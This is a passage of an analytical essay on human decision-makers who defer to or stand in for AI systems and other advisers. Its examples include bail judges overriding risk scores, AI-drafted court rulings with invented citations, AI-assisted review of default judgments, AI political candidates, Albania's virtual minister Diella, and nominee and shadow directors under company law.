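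It is hard to tell whether such overrides were right, because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have turned up in court. A lenient judge will also see more misconduct than a strict one, even if both are equally good at recognising risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the program at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 83 of every 100 defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 83 with the lowest scores. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the defendants whom lenient judges released gave some idea of how jailed defendants would have behaved.

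On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. At the city's release rate of 83 per cent, that means about two more in every 100 defendants missed court or were arrested again. Nine in ten judges did worse than the program, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

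Those shares depend on the estimates for defendants who stayed in jail. Without the random assignment, the data would be consistent with anywhere from none to 98 per cent of the judges doing worse than the program. But the researchers got similar results with several estimation methods, and when they counted only missed court dates or only new crimes. The law in that city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the measure is fairer to them than it would be in sentencing, where a judge may have several aims.

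The better judges overruled the program about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a supervisor could not have picked them out by their override rates. The better judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. After dealing with someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, the weaker judges also released fewer of the unrelated defendants who came next, by up to about 12 percentage points.

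These findings are awkward for anyone who treats counterfactual influence as good in itself. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, mentions studies of asylum cases in which judges' rulings differed enormously even though cases were assigned at random. Replacing one asylum judge with another would change many outcomes, so by the successor test these judges decide a great deal. But applicants have little reason to welcome this influence, because it makes their futures depend on which judge they happen to get. The review also lists well-documented faults in human judges, including anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure they see.

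Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule for oversight will suit every court. Most of the 62 judges would have done better by following the program, but requiring all of them to follow it would have wasted the knowledge of the few who could improve on it.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues tested whether a program changed judges' decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. Simply comparing the judges with the program would not have shown this. Court staff calculated Public Safety Assessment scores for everyone at a first hearing, but gave the judge a printout with the scores and a recommendation only if the case number was even. The first year of the trial produced 1,891 cases.

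| | Without the printout (943 cases) | With the printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signed promise to return | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Smaller cash bail (up to about $1,000) | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Larger cash bail | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The printout made almost no difference overall. However, a trial of this size could have missed a change of about four percentage points in the release rate, and a small average effect can result from opposite effects in different groups. Imai and colleagues found some signs that the printout made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men, although they call this evidence only suggestive.

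The trial also shows that an agreement rate can overstate how much a judge defers to a machine. The Good Men Project, an online magazine, reports that a single judge heard the cases and rejected 30 per cent of the recommendations. He accepted the other 70 per cent, but he probably reached most of those decisions for his own reasons, since the cases without a printout had much the same outcomes.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used the same trial to compare the judge with the program acting alone. By the magazine's account, the program did worse than the judge, whereas most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the program there. Dane County's judge may be one of the skilled tenth. He also had a police affidavit in every case and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job and family, while the city's judges usually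 decided from a report before the hearing. The city comparison also held the release rate fixed, which does not penalize a program for being too strict, and Imai and colleagues had found the Dane County recommendations needlessly severe unless a community places very high weight on preventing new crimes.

One judge is a weak basis for generalising. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to show that the estimated effect can depend on how the scored cases are divided among judges. A judge who sees a score in every case may come to rely on it more than one who sees it in half of them. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial in Utah to improve the same assessment. That trial at least records everything the judges could see, including the affidavits.

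### A score may inform but not determine

Wisconsin's Supreme Court had already tried to limit a score's influence on sentencing. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and received six years in prison. The sentencing judge mentioned that COMPAS, a commercial risk program, had rated him a high risk. Loomis could not find out how the program weighed its inputs, because its maker treated that as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the court upheld his sentence. It held that judges may consider such a score but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

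The sentencing judge had said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, which helped to persuade the court. But if that is true, the score did not inform the sentence, whereas a score that added a year would have partly determined it. The court's distinction between informing and determining a sentence makes more sense over many cases, in which a score might shift a judge's estimates without settling any case by itself. Measuring that would take something like the Dane County trial, because a judge can be sincere but wrong in saying she would have decided the same way without the score.

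In China, judges may have to write more when they disagree with the AI. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2022 that judges had to consult an AI system on their cases and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. Later that year the Supreme People's Court declared that AI could only assist judges, that its output was for reference and that the judge remained responsible for the decision. The reported requirement is compatible with this declaration, because a judge can be free to disagree and still, like the Polish clerks, have more to write if she does.

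*Loomis* requires extra writing from a judge who relies on the score. If the aim is to keep her thinking, this is better than requiring it from a judge who departs from the score. But either duty works only if an explanation takes some effort to write. A judge who can have AI generate one in seconds has little extra work whichever way she decides.

### What a judge owes the parties

A judge who decides a contested case usually has to give reasons, whereas a mayor can often approve something without saying why. The losing party can attack the judge's reasons on appeal, and a higher court can check them against the law and the record. The parties also have a claim to the attention of the person deciding their case. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute over rates set by the secretary of agriculture, the US Supreme Court said that "the one who decides must hear." Subordinates could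 sift and analyse the evidence, but the secretary had to consider it himself.

When the dispute came back in 1941, the Court said that lawyers should not have questioned the secretary about how he reached his decision, just as they could not question a judge. The parties therefore had a right to have him deliberate, but little besides the reasons he gave to show whether he had.

This weakens the argument that a perfectly faithful adviser makes checking unnecessary. An applicant gets everything he wanted even if the mayor signs his excellent permit unread, but when a judge signs an excellent ruling unread, the losing party gets the right result without being heard by anyone with the authority to decide. Some litigants would happily accept that in exchange for a faster and more accurate court, particularly in routine matters, but it is much harder to accept for someone about to lose a child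 or go to prison.

Judges have long signed opinions that their law clerks drafted, and few people regard this as a scandal. A clerk works for one judge, usually knows her view of the case before starting to write, and can tell her why a paragraph is there. The practice is easiest to defend when the judge has already decided the case and the clerk is writing up her decision. It is harder to defend when she first learns the decision from the draft, whether a clerk or an AI system wrote it.

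### Two withdrawn rulings

In October 2025 two US federal judges acknowledged, in letters to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that their staff had used AI on rulings the judges had since withdrawn. An intern working for Julien Neals in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for research on an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit. A law clerk working for Henry Wingate in Mississippi had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order blocking a state law against diversity programmes in education. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Lawyers in the cases noticed that the rulings contained quotations that did not exist and that Wingate's order named people who had nothing to do with the case.

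A year later the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, removed Wingate from the case for what it called "extraordinarily grave errors" (Overley, *'Grave Errors'*, 2026). Extracts in Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), a law firm's polemic against AI, show that the court held him responsible for the text, no matter who had written it. The court also said that the order had accepted the plaintiffs' claims while barely considering the defendants' arguments.

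Wingate deleted the invented facts but kept the order, saying the facts had played no part in his reasoning. The appeals court objected that he never explained why he had included them or why the order could stand without them. If his account is true, he was not a figurehead, because he made the decision himself and would have blocked the law whatever the draft contained. Letting software supply some of the reasons was still a serious failing in a judge.

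Official guidance deals mainly with errors of this kind. The US federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 allows judges and their staff to use AI, tells them to verify what it produces, and warns against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. Guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for anything they issue in their own name, but does not generally oblige them to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. Matthewman (2026), a judge, advises colleagues in *Judges On AI* to vet how their staff use AI so that invented citations don't reach their orders. A judge could follow most of this advice by checking every citation in an AI draft, without considering whether the other side should have won.

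### Whether written reasons reveal deference

A judge's reasons used to be some evidence that she had thought about the case, because they were hard to write. A judge who started with a conclusion might find that she could not write a convincing opinion for it, and change her mind. Suppose that half the judges in a court think their cases through and the other half just sign. Without AI, 95 per cent of the first group's opinions look well reasoned, compared with 20 per cent of the second group's. Someone who reads a well-reasoned opinion can be about 83 per cent confident that the judge thought about the case. If an AI system writes all the opinions, and 95 per cent of them look well reasoned in both groups, the reader's confidence falls to 50 per cent, the same as before she read the opinion.

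A reader could test an opinion by asking the same system to write an opinion for the other side. If both are convincing after a careful reading, the published reasons cannot explain why the judge chose that result. In many cases one of the two would be plainly worse, and having to give reasons would still limit the judge's choices, even if she had not written them. Deference to the system is therefore hardest to detect in close cases, where the parties depend most on the judge's own view.

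The system's explanation of its own recommendation may not help much either. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) cites research showing that a language model's explanation need not reflect how it reached its answer. A judge who adopts such an explanation may publish reasons that were neither hers nor the system's.

Like planted errors, invented citations show outsiders that a judge did not check a draft. But as AI systems make fewer of them, scandals like those of 2025 will become rarer even if judges read their drafts no more carefully. Appeals can also miss this lack of care, because higher courts generally accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, on the grounds that she heard the witnesses. If an AI system drafted the findings and she only skimmed them, the higher court defers to a judgment she never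 made. A note of her provisional view, written before she opened the draft, would be much better evidence of her own judgment than the finished opinion.

### Default judgments in Los Angeles

Worledge and colleagues tested an AI system with a more modest role, in a court where human review was already weak. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person does not respond, the company can ask for a default judgment. The court must then check that the company's papers meet the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, only 6 per cent of defendants in debt cases respond, and the court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements.

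The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy up old debts. In 4 per cent, a major defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, should have prevented any judgment. The researchers had picked 92 of the 188 at random from requests for judgment, not from judgments already granted. The court had granted all 92, including six with such defects. Even without AI, real authority over these judgments seems to lie largely with the companies that file the requests.

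In the experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with an assistant built on GPT-4.1, a language model OpenAI released in 2025. For each requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and showed the passage in the company's papers that supported it. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 26 per cent less time per requirement.

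The gain depended on the type of error. Students with the assistant caught 17 of the 18 reviews in which the company had asked for more than its original complaint allowed, and those without it caught 11. Of the 19 reviews in which the papers failed to establish the debtor's address, students with the assistant caught 12 and those without it caught 13. Assisted students also rejected fewer sound requests over minor defects. They corrected most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided.

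The students added little to what the assistant could do alone. On the date of the last payment, for example, students working alone were right 78 per cent of the time, the assistant alone 87 per cent, and the two together 88 per cent. On six of the seven requirements, the pair beat the assistant by between one and three percentage points, and on the seventh it did slightly worse. The pair's advantage was not statistically significant.

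This work suits an assistant because each question has a right answer that a person can check faster than she could find it. A cited passage makes it easy to confirm that the company stated a date, but is less useful for confirming that a document is missing. The average file was about 55 pages long and the assistant retrieved four or ten of those pages for each requirement, so the student would have to look through the rest herself. The students also had a checklist and more than twice as much time as the court's staff, who might rely on the assistant more.

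Even so, the court could gain influence by using the assistant. Its attorneys would probably agree with the assistant nearly all the time, so their override rate would look like that of people who had stopped thinking. But they would refuse some requests that they now grant, which would hurt the companies whose papers the court has been approving.

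## Candidates, party leaders and ministers who stand in for an AI

Judges who follow an AI draft seldom say so, but a few political candidates have openly asked for votes by promising that software would direct them. None of the candidates described here won a seat, so the evidence shows only what they promised, not how they would have acted in office.

Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* traces the idea of an AI candidate to 2017, when a Russian YouTuber organised a petition to put Alisa, a voice assistant made by the technology company Yandex, on the presidential ballot. He apparently never tried to submit the candidacy. Later, people got further by registering themselves as the candidates.

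### Victor Miller and VIC

Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024. He had built a chatbot called VIC on OpenAI's technology and promised that it would make the decisions, while he attended the meetings and signed the papers. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter can run for office. Miller was a qualified voter, so he stayed on the ballot as the legal candidate. Kayser-Bril points out that Miller's claim to have put an AI directly on the ballot was false. Miller received 327 of about 11,500 votes, just under 3 per cent.

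During the campaign OpenAI shut down the chatbot because its rules banned using its models for political campaigning. If a supplier did this after an election, the city would have a mayor whose main promise was to follow a system he could no longer use. The supplier could also replace the model with a newer one that gave different answers, and nobody in Cheyenne would have voted on the change.

Miller could have done exactly as VIC advised and still kept a good deal of control, because he would have chosen what to ask it and how many times. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose VIC recommends approving a land sale 60 per cent of the time and refusing it 40 per cent of the time. If the mayor wants to refuse and asks up to three times, he has a 78 per cent chance of getting that answer. He could then truthfully say that he had followed its advice. To rule this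 out, he would have to commit in advance to one wording, one set of documents and one attempt, and publish all of them.

### Systems that collect and count opinions

Steve Endacott, a businessman, stood in Brighton Pavilion at the British general election of July 2024. His system, AI Steve, was mainly meant to collect other people's opinions. It would talk to constituents and turn their suggestions into policies, which a panel of local people would score. Endacott, who was the registered candidate and would have taken the seat, promised to vote in Parliament accordingly. He received 179 votes, about 0.3 per cent. Andrew Gray, a lawyer, had made a similar offer in northern England the year before, using Polis, a program that looks for points of agreement in large groups. By Kayser-Bril's count, he got 99 votes out of 36,000.

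In Colombia, an AI candidate called Gaitana IA appeared on ballot papers on 8 March 2026. *'Gaitana IA'* (Acosta, 2026) identifies the two people behind it as Carlos Redondo Rincón, an engineer from the Senú community who was running for the Senate, and Luz Rincón, an Embera-Katío sociologist who was running for the House of Representatives. Both sought seats reserved for Indigenous people. Young members of a Senú community on the Caribbean coast had developed the platform as a digital version of their own meetings, in which people discuss a subject until they agree.

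Anyone in Colombia could sign up, propose a subject and join the debate. Natalia Aase, a co-founder, told Acosta that once an initiative had reached consensus, the people in the seats would "decide the direction of the proposed laws." It is unclear from this whether they would have had to vote with a majority of users or could have used their own judgment. Gaitana received fewer than 3,000 votes, less than 2 per cent of those cast for the Indigenous seat, and did not win a seat.

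Aase said that Gaitana, unlike ChatGPT, only organises the information that its users provide. If its two candidates had won and had always followed the users' majority, the users would have had the real authority and the software would only have counted their opinions. VIC was supposed to reach its own answers. Replacing the software, as with the mayor's system, would help to show whether it was only counting opinions. If the same opinions then led to a different result, the software would also be deciding something.

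Many systems would do some of both, because opinions have to be grouped into proposals before they can be counted. Suppose 1,000 users say how they want to spend next year's money: 450 ask for a clinic, 300 for repairs to the coast road, and 250 for repairs to the inland road. If the software treats the two kinds of repair as one proposal, roads win by 550 to 450. If it treats them as separate proposals, the clinic wins with 450. Both counts are accurate, and a user who checked her own vote would find it correctly recorded in either one.

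Gaitana's designers required at least 100 people to approve each decision. Aase argued that nobody can manipulate a hundred people without knowing who they are. But someone who wanted to pass a measure could open a hundred accounts unless the platform checked that each belonged to a different person. The platform used a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, which protects votes once they are recorded but doesn't verify who cast them.

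Demoex, a Swedish party, had already tried relaying online votes without any AI. It won a seat on the council of Vallentuna, a municipality near Stockholm, in 2002, and promised that its councillor would vote as the users of its website decided. It held the seat for about a decade. So a stand-in who relays votes can last in office, at least when the office is a single council seat and the stand-in has little to gain by breaking the promise.

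Relaying votes also takes time, which a legislature may not allow. If the government amends a bill an hour before the vote, the users can't debate it again, and their representative has to guess what they would want. A system like VIC could answer within the hour. A stand-in who began by counting votes might come to rely on software that predicts them, and real authority would move from the users towards whoever built the predictor.

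### An AI leader for a Japanese party

Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese party, proposed to put an AI in charge of a party instead of a public office. Its founder, Shinji Ishimaru, stepped down as leader after the party won no seats in the Tokyo assembly or the upper house of parliament in the summer of 2025. In September the party announced that an AI would lead it. Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student who worked on AI, became the party's legal leader and was to act as the AI's assistant.

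Okumura said that the AI would not dictate members' political activities, but would decide matters such as how to share out the party's resources. In a party with no members of parliament, choosing whose campaign to pay for could matter more than telling anyone how to vote. Japanese law requires a political organisation to register a named representative and a treasurer, so people would still have been answerable for the money.

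When the party made its announcement, it had not decided when or how to introduce the AI, and it is unclear whether it ever built one. Without a working system, Okumura would be an ordinary party leader, however his job was described.

### Why the promise does not bind

A party could write an AI's role into its rules and replace a leader who ignored it. Voters have no such power over the legislators they elect. Many constitutions give representatives a free mandate, so nobody can legally instruct them how to vote. Members of Germany's Bundestag answer only to their conscience, and France's constitution makes any binding instruction void. Britain's House of Commons resolved in 1947 that members must not let a contract with an outside body limit their freedom to act in Parliament. Endacott could tell voters that he would follow his panel's scores, but a contract obliging him to do so would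 have broken that rule.

The politician Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of this freedom in a speech to the voters of Bristol in 1774. He said a representative owed them his judgment and betrayed them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. He also thought it made no sense for one group to decide a question while another, hundreds of miles away, heard the arguments. This objection applies to an online majority that votes before the debate. It is weaker against an AI system that could read the whole debate before giving its advice, though a representative who had promised to obey that advice would still have given up his judgment.

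Under Colombia's constitution, the programme that a mayor or governor registered as a candidate is a mandate, and voters can petition for a recall vote if they think the official has abandoned it. A mayor who had registered a promise to follow an online platform would therefore run some legal risk by ignoring the platform. Gaitana's candidates, however, ran for Congress, whose members voters cannot recall. American courts don't generally enforce campaign promises, so Miller could have dropped VIC on his first day as mayor.

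Legislators can bind an officeholder more tightly by law. In the United States, voters formally choose electors, who then elect the president. The Supreme Court held in *Chiafalo v. Washington* (2020) that a state may punish an elector who breaks a pledge to support the candidate who won the state's popular vote. But that pledge covers one vote for a named person. A law that bound a mayor to an AI system would have to specify which version she must obey, who may write its instructions and what she should do when it is unavailable. Whoever controlled those details would take over much of the mayor's power.

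Officeholders may keep a promise even if no court will enforce it. When Germany's Greens entered the Bundestag in 1983, their rules required members to give up their seats to successors after two years. Most did, under pressure from colleagues and local branches. Petra Kelly, one of the party's best-known members, refused, and the party had no legal way to remove her. Miller and Endacott would have faced even less pressure to keep their promises, because neither had an established party that could refuse to nominate him again.

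The remaining way to punish a stand-in who breaks his promise to follow the AI is to vote him out at the next election, which may be years away and is no punishment if he doesn't want another term. Voters also have to know that he broke his promise. Suppose a mayor follows his system on 199 decisions and goes against it on the 200th, a land sale that makes a friend rich. He has followed the system 99.5 per cent of the time, and unless he has published its recommendation on the sale, nobody outside his office can tell that he departed from it.

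Because a declared stand-in's promise to follow an AI system doesn't bind him, he can ignore the system if someone tampers with it the night before a budget vote, as voters would presumably want. He can also ignore a sound recommendation that he dislikes, so the system has real authority only for as long as he chooses to give it. He has the same legal power as any other officeholder, and he may have more freedom than most because he campaigned on how he would make decisions and made few promises about what he would do in office.

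### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has reversed the arrangement by giving the AI a title while people make the decisions. Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. In September Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister, depicted as a woman in traditional dress. He said the government would transfer the choice of winners in public tenders from ministries to AI "step by step", according to Brussels Signal (2025).

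President Bajram Begaj never appointed Diella to the cabinet. His decree of 12 September made Rama prime minister and, in its second article, responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. A decree of 15 September appointed the other ministers, and all 16 listed in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* are people. The Albanian Government nevertheless calls Diella its Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence on its website. Rama later said, "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!", as quoted in Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*.

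Thirty-nine opposition MPs asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of the two decrees that mentioned Diella, arguing that the president had invented a new kind of ministry. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to 24-ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the judges found that Diella is an AI platform with no legal personality and that the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. They held that using a tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. The official or body that holds the power by law therefore remains responsible for what it does with the tool.

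On that reasoning, Rama is responsible for setting up and running Diella, and whoever has the legal power to award a contract is responsible for the award. But the ruling did not settle whether the arrangement was constitutional (ATV, *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke*). The court held that it could not review the decrees in the way the opposition wanted because they addressed one named person and laid down no general rules. Two judges disagreed and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

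There is no public evidence that Diella has decided any tender. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) describes a September 2026 investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, which found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear a year after its appointment. Reida Kashta, head of the procurement agency, told the network that the project was still in development and that the people in charge had only just finished writing the technical specifications.

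Ministers did lose control of tenders, though mainly to other people. Rama said that ministries no longer had anything to do with tenders because a central purchasing body had taken them over, according to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*. He had said in March 2026 that the government should complete its AI procurement reform in 2027, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026).

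In November 2026 Rama announced that work on the new system was beginning. By then the plan was for AI to analyse risks and prepare documents, as Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports. Diella would keep a file on each business so that bidders would not have to gather their own papers. Rama also announced that a second system, Gjoni, would work on procurement alongside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, contrary to the original idea, the process would not end on Diella's screen and anyone with concerns could check it by hand.

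This role is much smaller than choosing the winners, but it could still carry authority. If the system marks one bidder as risky and its rival as safe, officials may examine the first closely and hardly look at the second. If it also assembles both files, a losing company that checks every page by hand will see only what the system included. The manual check would protect bidders better if they could compare the files with their own records and see what triggered each warning.

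The people who run such a system could influence many contracts without signing any of them. Kayser-Bril warned soon after the appointment that they could favour a bidder by changing the software's code or training data, perhaps without leaving a trace. Prosecutors have since accused officials at AKSHI, the state agency that built and operates Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in exchange for bribes. ABC Color reported that, as of September, there was no sign that anyone had used Diella in the alleged scheme. The case undermines the claim that moving tenders to software would remove them from the control of corruptible people, though it doesn't confirm Kayser-Bril's warning.

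Diella has no formal authority and cannot refuse to sign anything, so it is not a figurehead in the usual sense. It is closer to what Bagehot called the dignified part of a constitution, meant to win public confidence for decisions that other people make. The actress Anila Bisha, whose face Diella uses, sued the government in April, saying she had agreed to lend her face and voice to an online assistant and not to a minister. Romania had tried something similar in 2023 with Ion, an "AI councillor" that was supposed to summarise what citizens wanted. Kayser-Bril reports that the prime minister's live conversation with Ion was staged.

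Diella still appeared as a minister in November 2026, when it introduced the procurement reform in a video message published by 24-ore (*Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). If the public comes to believe that Diella chooses who wins contracts, the officials who really choose may escape some of the blame for a bad one. This would be the reverse of the pattern Elish described, in which human operators take the blame for machines they barely control. Officials could still blame Diella politically, although the Constitutional Court's reasoning would prevent them from using it as a legal excuse.

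## Nominee directors and companies run by someone else

A nominee director holds the post on someone else's behalf but has all the legal powers of a company director, unlike Albania's virtual minister, which has a title but no legal power. The nominee is named on the public register and signs the accounts and contracts, while an investor, a parent company or a hidden owner may be giving the orders. Judges have had to work out who is responsible when such companies fail, and we can apply their reasoning to a board that always follows an AI system.

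### Directors who represent an investor

Many nominee directors are lawful. When two firms set up a joint venture, each usually appoints people to the venture's board. A lender, an investor or the workforce may also have the right to appoint a director to a company's board. The other directors know whom these nominees represent and expect them to read the board papers and argue like anyone else.

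A nominee director can't simply vote as he is told. In a 2008 judgment quoted by the legal blog Corporate Law and Governance (2008), Mr Justice Warren said that a nominee has the same duties as any other director, owes them to the company alone, and must normally give it his best independent judgment. Cripps' *Nominee directors*, a law firm's note on the English case *Hawkes v Cuddy*, explains that he may consider the interests of whoever appointed him, provided he genuinely believes that his decision is best for the company.

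Suppose an investor's factory offers the company parts for £10 million and a rival offers them for £9 million. The investor's nominee on the board may vote for the factory if he honestly thinks its reliability is worth the extra million. If he votes for it because the investor told him to, he breaks his duty, even though the minutes show the same vote. Cripps also doubts that the court's ruling helps much in practice, because many nominees work for the investor and would have to disobey their employer.

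### One man and 3,378 companies

A sham nominee sells his name and signature and does not try to direct the company. In the 1990s this was a local industry on Sark, a Channel Island with about 600 residents. *Stamping out the Sark Lark* (Piggott, 1999) reports that one resident, Philip Croshaw, had lent his name to 3,378 companies by January 1999, for between £50 and £400 each. If he had spent 2,000 hours a year on these companies, he could have given each about 35 minutes a year.

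That month the High Court in Manchester disqualified Croshaw from acting as a director of any UK company, in a case that lawyers usually cite as *Official Receiver v Vass*. A car hire firm on whose board he sat had failed with debts of £570,000, and he held posts in 1,312 other UK companies at the time. Taking on thousands of directorships was not itself illegal. Mr Justice Blackburne objected that Croshaw, having taken them on, "totally abrogates responsibility", as quoted in *‘Fatal Blow’ Against Sham Corporate Directors Not So Fatal After All*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. The title is a mocking reference to the British government's claim that the ruling had ended the trade.

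The Center for Public Integrity's *Secrecy for Sale* (2012) reports that ICIJ, the Guardian and the BBC identified 28 nominee directors who together served more than 21,500 companies, an average of about 770 each. For one part of the research, the same article gives lower figures of some 20 nominees and more than 19,000 companies. Both counts include only what the journalists found, and the full totals are unknown. Several of the nominees had moved from Sark to places such as Cyprus, Dubai and the Caribbean island of Nevis. Sarah Petre-Mears, who lived on Nevis for part of the year, was a director of more than 1,200 companies. For years a courier had brought her batches of company papers, which she signed for cash, according to KUNC's *The 38 year old woman who controls more than 1,200 companies* (2012).

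### What keeps a nominee obedient

Nominees have real powers. The lawyer for Jesse Hester, another former Sark resident, told ICIJ that his client could refuse to sign documents, change who controlled the bank accounts, enter into contracts and resign. A nominee who did any of these things at the wrong moment could ruin the hidden owner's plans. Owners protect themselves mainly by keeping the right to replace the nominee, since a company's shareholders can normally vote a director out. Owners may also promise to cover his costs if somebody sues him, which gives him less reason to worry about what he signs.

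The fees alone don't explain such obedience. Suppose a nominee earns £400 a year from each of 1,000 companies. If he refuses a suspicious order and loses that client, he loses £400 a year, while disqualification would cost him £400,000 a year. He should therefore refuse if he thinks the chance that obeying will get him disqualified is more than one in 1,000. But if a single agency sends him half his clients and would drop him for being difficult, refusing would cost him £200,000 a year, and he would be better off refusing only if he thought that chance was more than one in two.

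He also has to recognise a suspicious order, and his customers may be paying for someone who can't. ICIJ found that one firm in Panama told clients its nominees would be "completely ignorant to the happenings of your corporation". Unlike a sham nominee, who may have no files at all, the mayor who signs an AI system's drafts can read the files if she makes the time, and she has no agency to please.

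### Why a small fee is no excuse

Section 173 of the Companies Act 2006, the main statute on UK companies, requires every director to exercise independent judgment. RPC's *Oscars 2026*, a law firm's guide to directors' duties, explains that directors may rely on advice as long as they decide for themselves whether to follow it. The section makes an exception when the company has made an agreement that limits its directors' future choices, or when its constitution authorises what they do. RPC gives the example of a constitution that lets nominees follow the instructions of whoever appointed them.

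The Privy Council's *Central Bank of Ecuador and others v Conticorp SA and others* (2015) deals with a director who exercised no judgment. The Privy Council sits in London and hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, in this case the Bahamas. An investment fund there held loans, cash and shares with a face value of about $192 million, raised from depositors in Ecuador. Between December 1995 and March 1996 it transferred these assets to Conticorp, a company whose owners also controlled the fund behind the scenes, in return for securities in a banking group close to collapse. The fund's only director, Michael Taylor, signed everything as instructed.

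Taylor was paid $2,500 a year. The Privy Council held that this made no difference to his duties, and that a nominee may not surrender his discretion "however paltry the amount he may be paid" (quoted in Mondaq's *Central Bank of Ecuador and others v Conticorp SA and others*). According to CMS's *Lessons for nominee directors and their appointing shareholders*, the judges thought he would surely have refused if he had considered the fund's interests. He could therefore have prevented the loss by doing his job. The Privy Council also reversed two lower courts and held the people who gave him orders liable for dishonestly assisting his breach of duty.

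A director who follows instructions isn't always liable, however. In the Privy Council case *Ciban Management Corporation v Citco (BVI) Ltd and another* (2020), a man who secretly owned a company in the British Virgin Islands sent instructions to its director through a business associate. After about two years, the associate used the same channel to have the company's land sold without the owner's knowledge. The company sued the director for failing to check, and lost. According to the summary in New Law Journal's *Law digests* (2020), the court reasoned that an owner who chooses to hide his ownership takes the risk that his intermediary will betray him.

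The two cases are consistent if we consider whom the director's obedience hurt. In the first, depositors' money was at stake and the banks behind the fund were failing. In the second, the sole owner had himself taught the director to trust the associate. An owner who directs a board through an AI system takes a similar risk. If someone else gets into the system and changes its instructions, the directors will receive the usual kind of recommendation from the usual source and may have a good defence for following it.

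### Real influence and shadow directors

UK law also covers people who run a company without joining its board. Under section 251 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a shadow director is someone whose directions or instructions the directors are "accustomed to act" on. Giving professional advice that the directors follow does not by itself make someone a shadow director, so a company's solicitor normally isn't one.

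When a company keeps trading after its directors should have known it couldn't be saved, a court can order them to contribute to its debts. This applies to shadow directors too. The liquidator in *In re Hydrodam (Corby) Limited* (1994) sought such an order against 14 defendants, including the company's ultimate parent and that parent's own directors. Hydrodam's only registered directors were two Channel Island companies.

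Mr Justice Millett threw out the claims against two of those directors because the liquidator had offered no evidence that they had directed Hydrodam. Sitting on the board of a company that gives orders doesn't by itself make someone responsible for them. But he added that if a company had only titular directors, a court might infer that somebody else was in charge. Since 2008 section 155 has required every UK company to have at least one human director, which would rule out Hydrodam's board but not Croshaw.

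Lord Justice Morritt gave the fullest account of the test in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another* (2000). In his view, Parliament wanted to identify the people, other than professional advisers, who have "real influence in the corporate affairs of the company". The influence need not cover everything the company does. Advice can count as a direction, whatever the two sides call it, and nobody has to prove that the directors understood it as an order. The test can be met even if the directors thought about each piece of advice before taking it, and regardless of what they did when the person giving it offered none.

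That comes close to Aghion and Tirole's real authority, though judges have to rely on evidence of a pattern. Maitland Chambers' *Re Mea Corporation Ltd* describes a case in which the court found a shadow director even though the other directors had protested before doing as he said. An outsider who controls only one of several directors is not normally a shadow director, because the definition refers to "the directors" and the rest may outvote his ally. According to the law firm Walker Morris, a lender who insists on conditions to protect its own money is not necessarily a shadow director either.

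### A board that always follows its AI system

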